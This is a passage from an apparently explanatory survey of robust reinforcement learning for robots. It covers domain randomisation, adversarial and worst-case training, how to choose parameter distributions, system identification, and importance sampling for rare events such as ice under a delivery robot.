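| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Averaging over models raised the mean return by 89% compared with the single model. Optimising for the worst tenth instead of the average then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, which is a good trade if falls matter. At ε = 0.05, with only 12 episodes per update, both the mean and the 10th percentile were lower than at ε = 0.1. The scores don't vary smoothly with ε (ε = 0.5 did worse than ε = 1 on both measures), so small differences between rows probably mean little. The scores also come from a grid of parameter values rather than draws from the training distribution, so the mean only approximates J(π).

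Rajeswaran and colleagues simulated an error that the engineer had not anticipated by fixing the torso mass at 6 during training and varying only the other three parameters. The resulting policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass. Learning to handle varied friction and damping probably gives the policy a margin of balance that also helps with a heavier torso, but there is no guarantee of such a margin for every error the engineer overlooks.

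The last experiment tested the second loop, with a target whose mass and friction were far from the centre of the initial distribution. After five episodes on the target, the hopper could move forward for a whole episode without falling, and after 11 it had a good policy. Ordinary policy search from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 episodes on the target to do as well. The target was itself a simulator. The update relied on sampling the parameter space, which takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters.

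### Training against an adversary

EPOpt requires a list of uncertain parameters. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argue that no engineer can list every way a simulator may be wrong. They also object that maximising the mean assumes a known distribution and may leave many policies that fail in a new environment. They instead represent modelling errors as forces. For example, extra friction acts like a push against the direction of motion, and ice under the delivery robot acts like a push that keeps it sliding.

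A second neural network, the *adversary*, chooses these forces. It observes the same state as the robot's policy and receives the negative of the robot's reward, so it learns to push where it does the most harm. Training alternates between improving the policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. In one task, where a cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to push in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright. The cart must then speed up to save the pole and may run off the end of its track. A push the other way would do less harm because the cart could slow down.

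The adversary's maximum force has the same role as α. When it is zero, training is ordinary policy search, and as it rises, the policy trains on increasingly bad episodes. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces destabilise learning and that a strong enough adversary can make the task impossible.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" trained 50 policies per task, with and without an adversary, on simulated robots that swim, hop, run or walk. Adversarial training raised the mean return on all four tasks, even without disturbances at test time. The best policy's return rose from 5,093 to 5,444 for the runner and from 5,418 to 5,854 for the walker, but changed little for the other two. The adversarially trained policies were also more robust to changes in torso mass or friction, although neither had varied in training. Because the baseline was trained on one nominal simulator,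 these results don't show that using an adversary is better than averaging over varied simulators.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The theory of worst-case learning mostly uses *robust Markov decision processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, taking action a in state s leads to a next state s′ with a known probability P(s′ | s, a). The robust version allows these probabilities to be anywhere within a distance σ of nominal values, and scores a policy by its lowest expected return over all the possibilities. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the equation that the best policy satisfies:

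Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over allowed P of Σ P(s′) V(s′).

Here r is the reward, V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. Its nominal future value is 90. If the probabilities may shift by up to 0.1, its robust value is 80.

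This framework guarantees that repeatedly applying the equation converges quickly to the exact answer, and that a single policy is best from every starting state. Chi and colleagues report that when distance is measured by total variation, a common choice, the robust problem needs no more samples than the ordinary one. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it needs about a tenth as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the χ² divergence, it can need far more.

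These guarantees assume *rectangularity*, meaning that the worst probabilities at one state and action do not restrict those at any other. That suits gusts of wind, which can change at every step, but not a fixed unknown mass. A delivery robot takes longer to brake if it is heavy and is easier for the wind to push aside if it is light. A rectangular model can make the same robot heavy whenever it brakes and light whenever a gust arrives. No robot with a fixed mass can behave this way, so the policy drives more cautiously than any real mass would require.

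A *distributionally robust* objective is less extreme. It considers every distribution close to p(θ) and maximises the lowest average return among them. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, apply the idea to a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. If simulator k starts with weight ρₖ and the current policy has estimated value hₖ there, its new weight is proportional to

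ρₖ · exp(−βhₖ).

The algorithm sets β so that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones equals a fixed budget. A budget of zero gives the ordinary average, and a very large one puts all the weight on the worst simulator. In the loading hall, a budget above about 0.097 would raise the weight of ice past 10.7% and change the choice from moderate to cautious.

### The price of guarding against everything

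Critics of worst-case design usually object that it sacrifices everyday performance to protect against combinations of parameters that almost never occur. Kassarian and colleagues measured this loss for a flexible spacecraft whose controller must keep it pointed in the right direction. The model has 43 uncertain mechanical parameters, and the controller has 72 adjustable ones. They began with *H-infinity control*, a worst-case method that limits how strongly a system can amplify disturbances, and then replaced the worst case with the average over the worst 5% of cases.

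The controller had to react as little as possible to sensor noise while keeping a required stability margin and following commands quickly enough. In the table, lower numbers are better, and the stability measure should not exceed 1.

| Measure | Worst-case design | CVaR design |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to sensor noise, mean | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Reaction to sensor noise, worst case | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Stability measure, mean | 0.87 | 0.79 |
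| Stability measure, average of worst 5% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Stability measure, worst case | 0.93 | 2.05 |

Accepting very rare breaches of the stability requirement reduced the reaction to sensor noise by about 30%. The highest stability measure in 10,000 random samples was 1.58, so the value of 2.05 is very rare. Kassarian and colleagues conclude with 99.99% confidence that at least 99.9% of cases lie below 1.58.

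The design combines a tail method with a worst-case requirement. It relaxes the size of the stability margin but still requires the spacecraft to be stable for every allowed combination of parameters. At a measure of 2.05, it keeps a bit less than half the required margin. This combination seems sensible when a mission could survive some failures but not others. The results depend on the assumed distributions, which were mostly bell curves cut off at three standard deviations. If extreme values are more common than in those distributions, the design will fall short of the required margin more often.

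Control engineers also use the *scenario approach*, which considers only the worst of a random sample of parameter settings. Fujinami and colleagues describe it as less conservative than optimising for the worst of all possible settings, while still giving probabilistic guarantees. They add that worst-case methods may not scale well to complex nonlinear systems, where averaging remains practical.

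### Comparisons on simulated robots

Few such guarantees exist for neural-network policies, so the evidence for them is mostly experimental. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compares several training methods on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters. One of the methods, M2TD3, comes from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022). It learns how a policy's value depends on the environment parameters, changes the parameters to lower that value, and improves the policy under the changed parameters. Scores in the table are scaled so that training on the nominal simulator scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

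| Training method | Average over parameters | Worst parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial forces (Pinto and colleagues) | −0.30 | 0.33 |

Domain randomisation was best on average and M2TD3 in the worst case, as their objectives would suggest. Although domain randomisation doesn't optimise for the worst case, it achieved about half of M2TD3's worst-case improvement. Adversarial training improved the worst case but lowered the average, which fell below that of nominal training on three of the five robots. Zouitine and colleagues take this as an example of how robust methods can produce policies of little practical use. The scores varied a lot between runs, particularly for a humanoid learning to stand up, so the worst-case ranking is less certain than the averages in the table suggest.

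Kim and Sreenath tested performance outside the training range. Their simulated quadrotor had to move a load on a flexible cable along a set path. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m, while the harder test used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and disturbances up to twice as strong.

| Training method | Error within training range (cm) | Error outside it (cm) | Crashes outside it |
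|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Adversarial forces | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

Here EPOpt's caution hurt its accuracy under familiar conditions, where it had the largest error, and gave it little or no advantage over domain randomisation under unfamiliar ones. Kim and Sreenath's method, which combines the reweighting of simulators with an adversary at each time step, avoided both problems. But the errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, and the crash rates come from only 20 episodes, of which the reported 12% and 16% would not be whole numbers. The gap between EPOpt and domain randomisation is too small to mean much.

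Results also depend heavily on whether the test conditions resemble those in training. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart, with 20 runs per method. Randomising the masses cut the cost at the worst mass combination from 19.4 to 11.8, but raised the cost under a strong sideways push from 28.8 to 53.6. Adversarial pushes in training changed both results only slightly. On a harder task with two linked poles, though not on the single pole, Lee and Lee obtained much better results by rewarding the adversary for the damage it did relative to the squared size of its push, which discourages it from simply pushing harder. With a fairly strong push, that controller fell in 8% of two-pole episodes, compared with at least 54% for the rival methods in the main comparison.

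A learned adversary can find weaknesses that random draws miss. *Keep on Going* (2025) compared domain randomisation with adversarial training on simulated humanoids, using the same kinds and sizes of disturbance for both. The adversarially trained policies were more robust.

Averaging can produce over-cautious policies too. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe for all of them, and so perform conservatively even on the nominal robot. It recommends measuring the important quantities as accurately as is practical and randomising only what remains uncertain.

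## Choosing the distribution over environment parameters

The average and tail objectives both depend on the target distribution, p(θ). Engineers get its probabilities from expert judgement, records of past operation or trials on the machine.

### Expert ranges, records and trials

The quickest method is to ask someone who knows the machine for the lowest and highest plausible values of each parameter, then sample uniformly between them. The resulting distribution is easy to read and check, but it describes the expert's beliefs crudely because it makes values at the edge of the range as probable as those in the middle, and values just outside it impossible.

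Records are useful for estimating the probability of events that recur, such as ice or broken parts. If the loading hall had ice on 3 of the last 150 days, the obvious estimate for the probability of ice on a given day is 2%. Records are least informative about the rarest events. For example, a fault that occurs on one mission in 1,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from the records of 200 missions.

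Trials improve an initial judgement through Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′.

Here p(θ) is the prior, the engineer's distribution before the trial, and p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed data D if the parameters equal θ. The posterior, p(θ | D), becomes the new target distribution. Suppose the engineer estimates from the data sheet that the delivery robot weighs 40 kg, with a standard deviation of 2 kg. A braking trial then gives an estimate of 43 kg, with a standard deviation of 1 kg. If both errors are normally distributed, the posterior has a mean of 42.4 kg and a standard deviation of 0.9 kg. The adaptation step in EPOpt applies the same rule to several parameters.

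More trials would narrow p(θ) down to a single mass, but it stays divided between dry and icy floors however long the records are.

### How the probability of ice decides the speed

As before, the fast policy is best on average when the chance of ice is below about 0.21%, and the cautious policy is best when it is above about 10.7%. The loss in expected return from a wrong estimate of this chance depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low.

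| Probability of ice | Fast | Moderate | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.9 | 89.7 | 60.0 |
| 2% | −2 | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| 5% | −155 | 75.5 | 59.5 |
| 15% | −665 | 46.5 | 58.5 |

Choosing the moderate policy when the probability of ice is 0.1% loses about 5 points per delivery, while choosing the fast policy when the probability is 2% loses 86. If the estimate is uncertain, overestimating the probability of ice therefore loses less than underestimating it.

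When records are short, the prior can determine the result. Suppose the engineer starts by treating every frequency of ice on the floor, from 0 to 100% of days, as equally likely. After k icy days out of n, the probability of ice on the next day is (k + 1)/(n + 2), assuming the days are independent. For a single delivery, only this probability matters, because each speed's average return is linear in the probability of ice.

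After 100 days without ice, the formula gives a probability of ice of about 1%, so the engineer should choose the moderate speed. The fast speed would be justified only after 480 ice-free days in a row. An engineer who used the raw frequency of ice, which is zero from the start, would choose the fast speed on the first day.

The choice is closer when three days out of 30 are icy. The raw frequency of 10% favours moderate, while the formula's 12.5% favours cautious. An engineer with a prior equivalent to having seen one icy day in 50 would estimate 4/80, or 5%, and choose moderate. With 30 icy days out of 300, all three estimates favour moderate. But icy days cluster in cold spells, so 300 days of records contain less information than 300 independent days would.

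### How wide to make the ranges

A range that is too narrow may exclude the real machine's value, and the risk of at least one such error grows with the number of parameters. If an engineer sets ten independent ranges, each with a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all ten do is about 60%.

Widening every range reduces this risk but makes the policy more conservative. In the one-step control problem, where b is the unknown effect of a command, suppose b equals its mean of 1 but the engineer assigns it a standard deviation of σ. The command with the best average return then leaves a fraction σ²/(1 + σ²) of the error uncorrected, which is 1% for σ = 0.1, 20% for σ = 0.5 and 50% for σ = 1. When σ is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the uncorrected error.

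Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, tested how the width of the training ranges affects performance on real robots, mostly using a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying a 4.7 kg payload. The ordinary ranges scaled the mass of the robot's base by 0.8 to 1.2 and moved its centre of mass by up to 10 cm. The wide ranges roughly doubled these variations. They gave worse results on four of the five tasks, raising the error on a forward jump by 75%, but reduced the error by 15% on the fifth task, tilting the body on command. The best width therefore depends on the task as well as on what the engineer knows.

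*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a study of legged robots with a 15 kg payload, reports that policies that estimate the parameters while acting also tended to be conservative after training over a wide range. Very wide ranges can slow training too, because the same network has to learn to control machines that differ more from one another.

Many published ranges seem to be based more on custom than on evidence. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz list ranges for eight quantities in their quadruped study but give no measurements to support them. They describe the variation as 5% to 20% in the text, but in their table they allow the masses of the robot's links to increase by up to 30%.

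Other ranges come from trial and error. *HuMBLE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that learn from human motion, describes two choices of what to randomise. Its developers randomised joint friction for the Atlas R1 because its ankle linkage tends to stick, so that choice rests on evidence about the robot. On the Unitree G1, the trained policy made the ankles too stiff, so the developers added random bumps to the simulated ground. The size of those bumps fixed a fault in the policy and shouldn't be read as an estimate of how rough real floors are. Training on a distribution that deliberately differs from p(θ) can still be useful.

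### Parameters that vary together

Sampling each parameter from its own range treats the parameters as independent, but a payload changes a robot's mass, centre of mass and resistance to rotation together. Independent sampling can produce a robot that is several kilograms heavier yet easier to rotate. Some combinations are physically impossible, and Sobanbabu and colleagues wrote the mass properties in a mathematical form that excludes them.

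Data can also link parameters that are physically unrelated. Suppose a trial shows that the delivery robot accelerates at 2 m/s². The motors could be pushing a 40 kg robot with 80 N or a 44 kg robot with 88 N. The trial fixes the ratio of force to mass but leaves both values uncertain. An engineer who then varies force and mass independently by up to 10% trains the policy on accelerations from 1.6 to 2.4 m/s², most of which the trial has already ruled out. Sampling both values from a joint posterior would keep their ratio close to 2 m/s².

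The Go2 experiment shows how linked parameters can distort an estimate. After adding the 4.7 kg payload, Sobanbabu and colleagues fitted the robot's parameters to its recorded motion. The fitted mass of the base rose by only 2.4 kg, while its resistance to rolling rose to more than 15 times the default value. They call the second increase unexpectedly large and suggest that the robot rolled and pitched too little for the fit to separate the parameters. The fitted model still predicted the robot's motion better than the default one did, so its values may work well together even if they are not individually correct.

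The default mass plus the payload gives an expected mass of 11.6 kg, but the fitted mass is 9.4 kg. A range of 20% either side of the fitted value only reaches 11.2 kg, so it is too narrow to include the expected mass.

### Fitting the distribution to logged data

*Offline domain randomisation* fits the training distribution to logs that the real machine has already produced, so it needs no further trials. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, studied when this works. A log consists of N transitions, each recording that action a in state s led to state s′. The method assumes that θ follows a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, and chooses the μ and Σ that maximise

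Σᵢ log E[ P(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, θ) ],

where the first Σ denotes a sum over transitions, P is the probability that the simulator gives to a transition, and E averages over θ. The policy then trains on the fitted distribution.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, μ approaches the true θ and the covariance shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that:

- The simulator matches the real system exactly at some θ.
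- The logged transitions are independent of one another.
- The simulator's transition probabilities are bounded and change continuously with θ.
- The search covers a bounded region.
- Every candidate distribution gives each logged transition at least some fixed positive probability.
- Only the true θ, with no spread around it, reproduces the real transition probabilities.

An extra smoothness condition strengthens the result from convergence in probability to convergence with probability one. Neither version says how much data is enough.

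The first and last assumptions are the hardest to satisfy. For instance, if the log contains no hard braking, many distributions may fit it equally well. The estimate then approaches this set of distributions, and more data of the same kind cannot identify the right one.

If no θ matches the real system, the policy's loss can grow by up to 4H²Δ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and Δ is the largest difference between the real and fitted transition probabilities. This bound is weak for long episodes. With 1,000 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss can never exceed 1,000, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below 1/4,000.

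The fitted covariance also differs from the spread of a posterior. The formula averages over θ separately for every transition, as if the robot's mass could change at each step. For a mass that never changes, the best fit may therefore have almost no spread, even when the log is short and the estimate is poor. A posterior is computed for a single mass across the whole log and stays wide until the data narrow it. With unlimited data, offline domain randomisation amounts to training on a nominal simulator at the true θ.

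Fickinger and colleagues recognise this risk and add a bonus for entropy, a measure of spread. They tested it on a simulated arm lifting an object, with four unknown masses. With the bonus, the combined error in the estimated masses fell from 6.19 to 1.44 kg using 20 logged trajectories, and from 3.35 to 2.28 kg using 40. But the bonus did not consistently widen the distribution, and the error with the bonus was higher with 40 trajectories than with 20. The search ranges were also centred exactly on the true masses, so taking the middle of each range, without using the logs, would have given zero error. The experiment did not test whether the new estimates led to better policies.

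The first version of the paper also included a bound against uniform randomisation. It built on *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), which bounds how much return a policy loses on the real system when it trains on M candidate simulators with equal probability. Leaving out constants, the bounds for candidates that may be hard to tell apart are:

| Training distribution | Bound on the lost return |
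|---|---|
| Uniform over M simulators | √(M³H log(MH)) |
| Fitted to a large enough log | √(MH log(MH)) |

The second bound is smaller by a factor of M because the fitted distribution gives the real system a higher probability. If a policy's average loss over the training distribution is g, and the real system has probability α in that distribution, the loss on the real system is at most g/α. Under uniform randomisation, α is 1/M, so the loss is at most Mg. After enough data, the fitted distribution gives the real system a fixed probability, such as one half, so the loss is at most 2g.

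With 100 candidates, the bound for the uniform distribution is below the largest possible loss only when episodes are longer than about 20 million steps, compared with about 1,200 steps for the fitted distribution. But both bounds are upper limits on the loss, and the fitted one assumes that the log is already enough to identify the right simulator. The revised paper no longer lists this comparison among its results.

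### The case for measuring more and randomising less

Some roboticists think that the effort spent choosing a distribution should go into improving the simulator instead. A particular robot has one mass and one set of motors, so most of the machines in a wide training distribution don't exist, and a policy that has to cope with them all will perform worse on the real robot. Randomising parameters also cannot add effects that the simulator's equations leave out, such as the torque that real motors lose near their limits.

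In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues object that randomisation does not improve the simulation model and often makes policies too conservative. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), by the same team, adds that the real system is not guaranteed to lie inside the chosen ranges.

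Certainty equivalence is efficient in linear quadratic control once the estimates are accurate enough, which gives this view some support. Measurement can also be quick, as in the 2026 paper, where fitting three motor parameters to recorded motion took about 1.4 minutes of computing.

The argument is strongest for fixed properties of a single machine. It doesn't apply to conditions that keep varying by chance, such as ice, and a policy for a whole production line has to cope with differences between robots. Even an accurate measurement can go out of date if the parameter drifts during deployment.

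### Tests on legged robots

Sobanbabu and colleagues call their identification method SPI-Active. It has four steps:

1. Run the robot with existing policies and record its commands and motion.
2. Replay the commands in many simulators with different parameters, and search for the parameters that best reproduce the recorded motion.
3. Use the fitted model to find new commands whose results would reveal the most about the parameters.
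4. Run those commands on the robot and fit the parameters again.

The table gives the error on each task relative to a policy trained on the nominal model with the ordinary ranges, which scores 1.

| Task | Wide ranges | After the first fit | After the second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump with a turn | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following a velocity | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
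| Tilting the body | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Following a velocity (G1 humanoid) | 1.10 | 0.87 | not tested |

Identification clearly helped, and choosing informative commands for the second fit helped further. On the tilting task, however, the first fit did worse than widening the ranges, probably because the first set of recordings contained little information about the parameters that affect tilting.

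Sobanbabu and colleagues tried two sets of randomisation ranges and report no search for the best width, so they didn't compare their method with well-chosen randomisation. Their policies based on fitted models also trained with the ordinary randomisation ranges, so the experiment mainly shows the benefit of centring those ranges on a better model.

Much of that benefit came from the motor model. The fitted simulator included the loss of torque near the motors' limits, which both randomised baselines left out. In a separate comparison of motor models, including this loss with a separate limit for each motor type cut the error by 45% on the forward jump and 24% on the jump with a turn. A randomised simulator could include the same effect, so part of the advantage comes from better equations, not from measuring parameters instead of randomising them.

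The two papers by Kovalev and colleagues used *differentiable simulation*, in which the computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the simulated motion. An optimiser can use these derivatives to improve the fit. In the 2025 study, they clamped a motor from a small two-legged robot to a table, attached a rod of known mass and recorded how it moved. They then fitted the motor's friction, damping and effective inertia. On new recordings, the fitted model's mean squared error was about an eighth that of a baseline with no friction or damping.

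They next trained one walking policy with the fitted motor model and one with the baseline model, and gave each ten seven-second runs on the real robot. The fitted model raised the average distance walked from 1.12 to 1.64 m (46%) and reduced the average unwanted turn from 109° to 27° (75%). Neither policy used domain randomisation, so the comparison shows that a fitted motor model is better than one with no friction, but not whether it is better than randomisation.

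The 2026 paper repeats these walking figures, again without randomisation, so they count as one result. Its new evidence comes from a motor with a 210:1 gear ratio, for which Kovalev and colleagues compared models fitted to recorded motion with a neural network trained on torque measurements from a test stand.

| Motor model | Average position error (milliradians) |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained on test-stand data | 14.20 |
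| Three parameters fitted to motion | 8.73 |
| Neural network fitted to motion | 7.54 |

The test stand mostly measured steady operation, which probably explains why it was a poor guide to rapid movements. Repeating the three-parameter fit from 25 random starting points gave almost the same values each time, and the motor's stiffness varied by only about 0.4%. The model's predictions were still off by an average of 8.73 milliradians, or half a degree. The small variation reflects the optimiser's consistency rather than the model's accuracy, so training ranges based on it would be far too narrow.

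A flexible model fitted to data can also mislead the policy search. *Beyond Domain Randomization* trains a neural network to predict the robot's motion and adapts the policy inside that learned model. In one example, the network predicted that a policy would walk stably, but the policy failed catastrophically in the simulator used as ground truth. Some randomisation around a fitted model could guard against policies that exploit the model's errors.

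Engineers often combine measurement with randomisation. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained a neural network on recorded joint motion to imitate their robot's motors, while still randomising friction and mass. Before they added the motor network, they had significant trouble transferring policies to the real robot. A fairer test of nominal against fitted parameters would use the same motor equations for both, tune the width of the ranges around each, and compare the best policy from each on the real robot. None of these studies did this, so they don't show how far an engineer can safely narrow the ranges after measuring the robot.

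## Why ordinary search misses rare, severe cases

Tuning on a simulated dry floor leads an engineer to choose the fast speed, however many runs the engineer makes. An engineer who has a sound p(θ) and aims for the best average return, J(π), can make the same choice by estimating that average from too few random runs. More runs correct this error, but the number needed can be very large.

### How often random runs miss the ice

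Suppose the simulator draws a new floor for every run, with a 2% chance of ice and a dry floor otherwise, and the engineer runs each speed once. The fast speed ranks first 98% of the time, because it scores 100 on a dry floor and neither of the other speeds can score that much on any floor. However, its average return is −2, while the moderate speed's is 84.2.

Averaging over more runs reduces the noise only slowly. The standard deviation of the fast speed's score is about 714 for a single run and still 71 for the average of 100. With 100 runs, there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that no floor was icy, in which case the fast speed scores exactly 100 and wins. The sample standard deviation would not reveal the problem, because it is zero when all 100 returns are identical. Getting the chance of missing the ice below 1% takes 228 runs, or about 4,600 for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 episodes.

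Ice is a *significant rare event* here, meaning an improbable setting whose return is so extreme that it changes which policy has the best average. If the fast speed's return on ice were above −690, it would still have the best average, and overlooking ice in the search would do no harm. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) likewise exclude infrequent events that have no noticeable effect on a policy's value.

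### Why a longer search can make the choice worse

A search scores many policies and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the policy's true average plus some luck, so the winner tends to be a policy that was lucky. Suppose the search tries 20 speeds that all perform like the fast one and scores each on a separate sample of 100 floors. There is a 94% chance that at least one speed gets a sample with no icy floors, and that speed will score higher than the moderate one. Trying more candidates makes a bad choice more likely, even though every score is unbiased.

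Running all the speeds on the same 100 floors brings the risk back down to 13%, because one icy floor then exposes all the fast speeds at once. The engineer should also score the winner again on fresh floors, since its first score is probably too high. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) caution in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* that the failure rates they report, which are the lowest among several rounds of training, "may be optimistic due to selection".

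### A robot arm that can hit a wall or break a joint

Paul and colleagues also tested ordinary search methods on their simulated three-joint arm. Here the policy sets the joint angles directly, and the cost is 100 times the distance between the arm's tip and the target.

In one task, the arm is mounted on a mobile robot whose estimate of its own position may be wrong, so a wall is occasionally much closer than expected. The wall has 20 possible positions. The three farthest have a combined probability of 82%, while the ten nearest have a probability of 0.75% each. A collision adds 2,500 to the cost. An arm position that would hit the wall at all ten of the nearest positions therefore adds about 188 to the average cost, as much as missing the target by 1.9 units, which is more than the arm's whole side-to-side reach of 1.43 units.

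In the other task, setting the first joint to certain angles carries a 5% chance of breaking it, which incurs a penalty of 2,000. Choosing such an angle adds about 100 to the average penalty, but the joint doesn't break in 95% of single runs.

Paul and colleagues tried two policy gradient methods. REINFORCE takes a step of fixed relative size along the estimated gradient. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) also limits how much each update can change the policy's behaviour. Both methods solved both tasks when there was no wall or breakage. With these rare events included, both quickly settled on poor policies and did not recover within 10,000 simulator calls. TRPO failed with all three neural network sizes tried. Paul and colleagues' own method, ALOQ, deliberately chooses which θ to simulate, and it solved both tasks with the rare events included.

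Paul and colleagues explain that the two gradient methods did not encounter the rare events often enough. Some events must have happened, since a policy that kept using the risky joint angles for 10,000 calls would have broken the joint about 500 times. Noise in the gradient is a more likely problem. A batch without a breakage favours moving closer to the target whatever the risk, while a batch with one produces a huge correction that depends on whatever else happened in that episode. Larger batches or other step sizes might have helped, but the paper gives only one step-size setting for each method.

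### Simulating every case

If θ takes only a few values, the engineer can simulate each policy at all of them, as with the delivery robot's two floors. But the number of settings grows quickly with the number of parameters. Four legs of Paul and colleagues' six-legged robot may each be intact, shortened or missing, which gives 3⁴ = 81 settings, and ten such parts would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

Enumerating the settings of θ removes the randomness from sampling θ, but not the randomness within each episode. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, enumerated the settings when computing gradients for two simulated running robots. This worked better than drawing θ at random, but not as well as their method, which adjusts how often the rare event appears during training.

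*Stratified sampling* is a version of this that needs fewer episodes when parameters have many values. The engineer divides the settings into groups, runs a fixed number of episodes in each, and weights each group's average by its probability. Suppose the fast speed's returns also vary within each floor type, with a standard deviation of 20 on dry floors and 1,000 on icy ones. The estimated average then has a standard error of about 73 with 100 ordinary random runs, but only about 4 with 50 dry and 50 icy runs. The engineer has to know in advance that icy floors need their own group.

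### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws θ from a training distribution q(θ) in which the rare cases are common, and corrects for this by multiplying each return by the weight

p(θ) / q(θ).

The average stays correct because a setting that q(θ) makes 25 times too common counts for a 25th as much. In symbols,

Σ q(θ) · [p(θ) / q(θ)] · f(π, θ) = Σ p(θ) f(π, θ) = J(π).

This requires q(θ) to be positive wherever p(θ) is.

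Suppose the engineer simulates ice half the time, so q(ice) = 0.5. A dry run has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, and an icy run 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. At the fast speed, the weighted score is 196 for a dry run and −200 for an icy one, with equal probability. The mean is still −2, but the standard deviation falls from 714 to 198, so the engineer needs about a thirteenth as many runs for the same precision.

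However, the same q(θ) makes the scores of the other two speeds noisier. The cautious speed earns nearly the same return on both floors, but its weighted score jumps between 117.6 and 2. Dividing the total by the sum of the weights, instead of by the number of runs, removes this extra noise but adds a small bias that disappears as the number of runs grows. The table gives the standard deviation per run, and the values in the last column are large-sample approximations.

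| Speed | Ordinary sampling | Half the runs on ice | Half on ice, divided by the sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 714 | 198 | 200 |
| Moderate | 41 | 92 | 11 |
| Cautious | 1.4 | 58 | 0.4 |

Suppose the engineer tests all three speeds on the same ten random floors. With ordinary sampling, the engineer picks the fast speed 82% of the time and the moderate speed 17% of the time. Making half the floors icy on average and applying the weights leads the engineer to pick the moderate speed almost 99% of the time.

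Oversampling can go too far. With q(ice) = 0.999, dry runs are rare and each carries a weight of 980, which raises the standard deviation for the fast speed to about 3,100. For the simple weighted average, the best q(θ) is proportional to p(θ) times the size of the return f(π, θ). Ice would then appear in 50.5% of runs for the fast speed but only 4.3% for the moderate one. The engineer can't calculate these percentages in advance, because they depend on the returns the runs are meant to measure. They also change whenever the search moves to a new policy.

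### Learning how often to simulate the event

Frank and colleagues adjust the sampling rate while the simulation runs. Their method evaluates a fixed policy in a simulator where a rare event has true probability ε, but the engineer can set a different probability ε̂. Steps with the event receive the weight ε/ε̂, and steps without it receive (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). The algorithm starts with ε̂ = 0.5, keeps running estimates of how much the rare event and normal operation each contribute to the policy's value, and moves ε̂ towards the rare event's share of the total. For the fast speed, the contributions are 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 and 0.98 × 100 = 98 in size, so the rare event's share is again 50.5%.

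One experiment used a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities, where each link fails about once every 1,460 days and undelivered traffic incurs heavy penalties. The algorithm being tested raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days per link. Its estimate of the policy's value settled quickly, while an ordinary learning method's estimates varied widely and took much longer to settle. The ordinary method reached the same value on longer runs, so random sampling only slowed it down here.

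To use the method, the engineer must know which event matters and its true probability, and must have a simulator setting that controls how often it occurs. The event must also be independent of the policy's actions. Ice meets this condition because the weather doesn't depend on the robot's speed, but a crash doesn't meet it because it can depend on that speed. The method also only evaluates a policy that somebody has already chosen.

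*OFFER* (off-environment reinforcement learning; Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removes some of these requirements and searches for the policy at the same time. It alternates between two updates: one improves the policy with an importance-weighted gradient step, and the other changes q(θ) to reduce the variance of the next gradient estimate. Nobody has to specify which settings are dangerous, because the second update accounts for those that cause large variance in the gradient.

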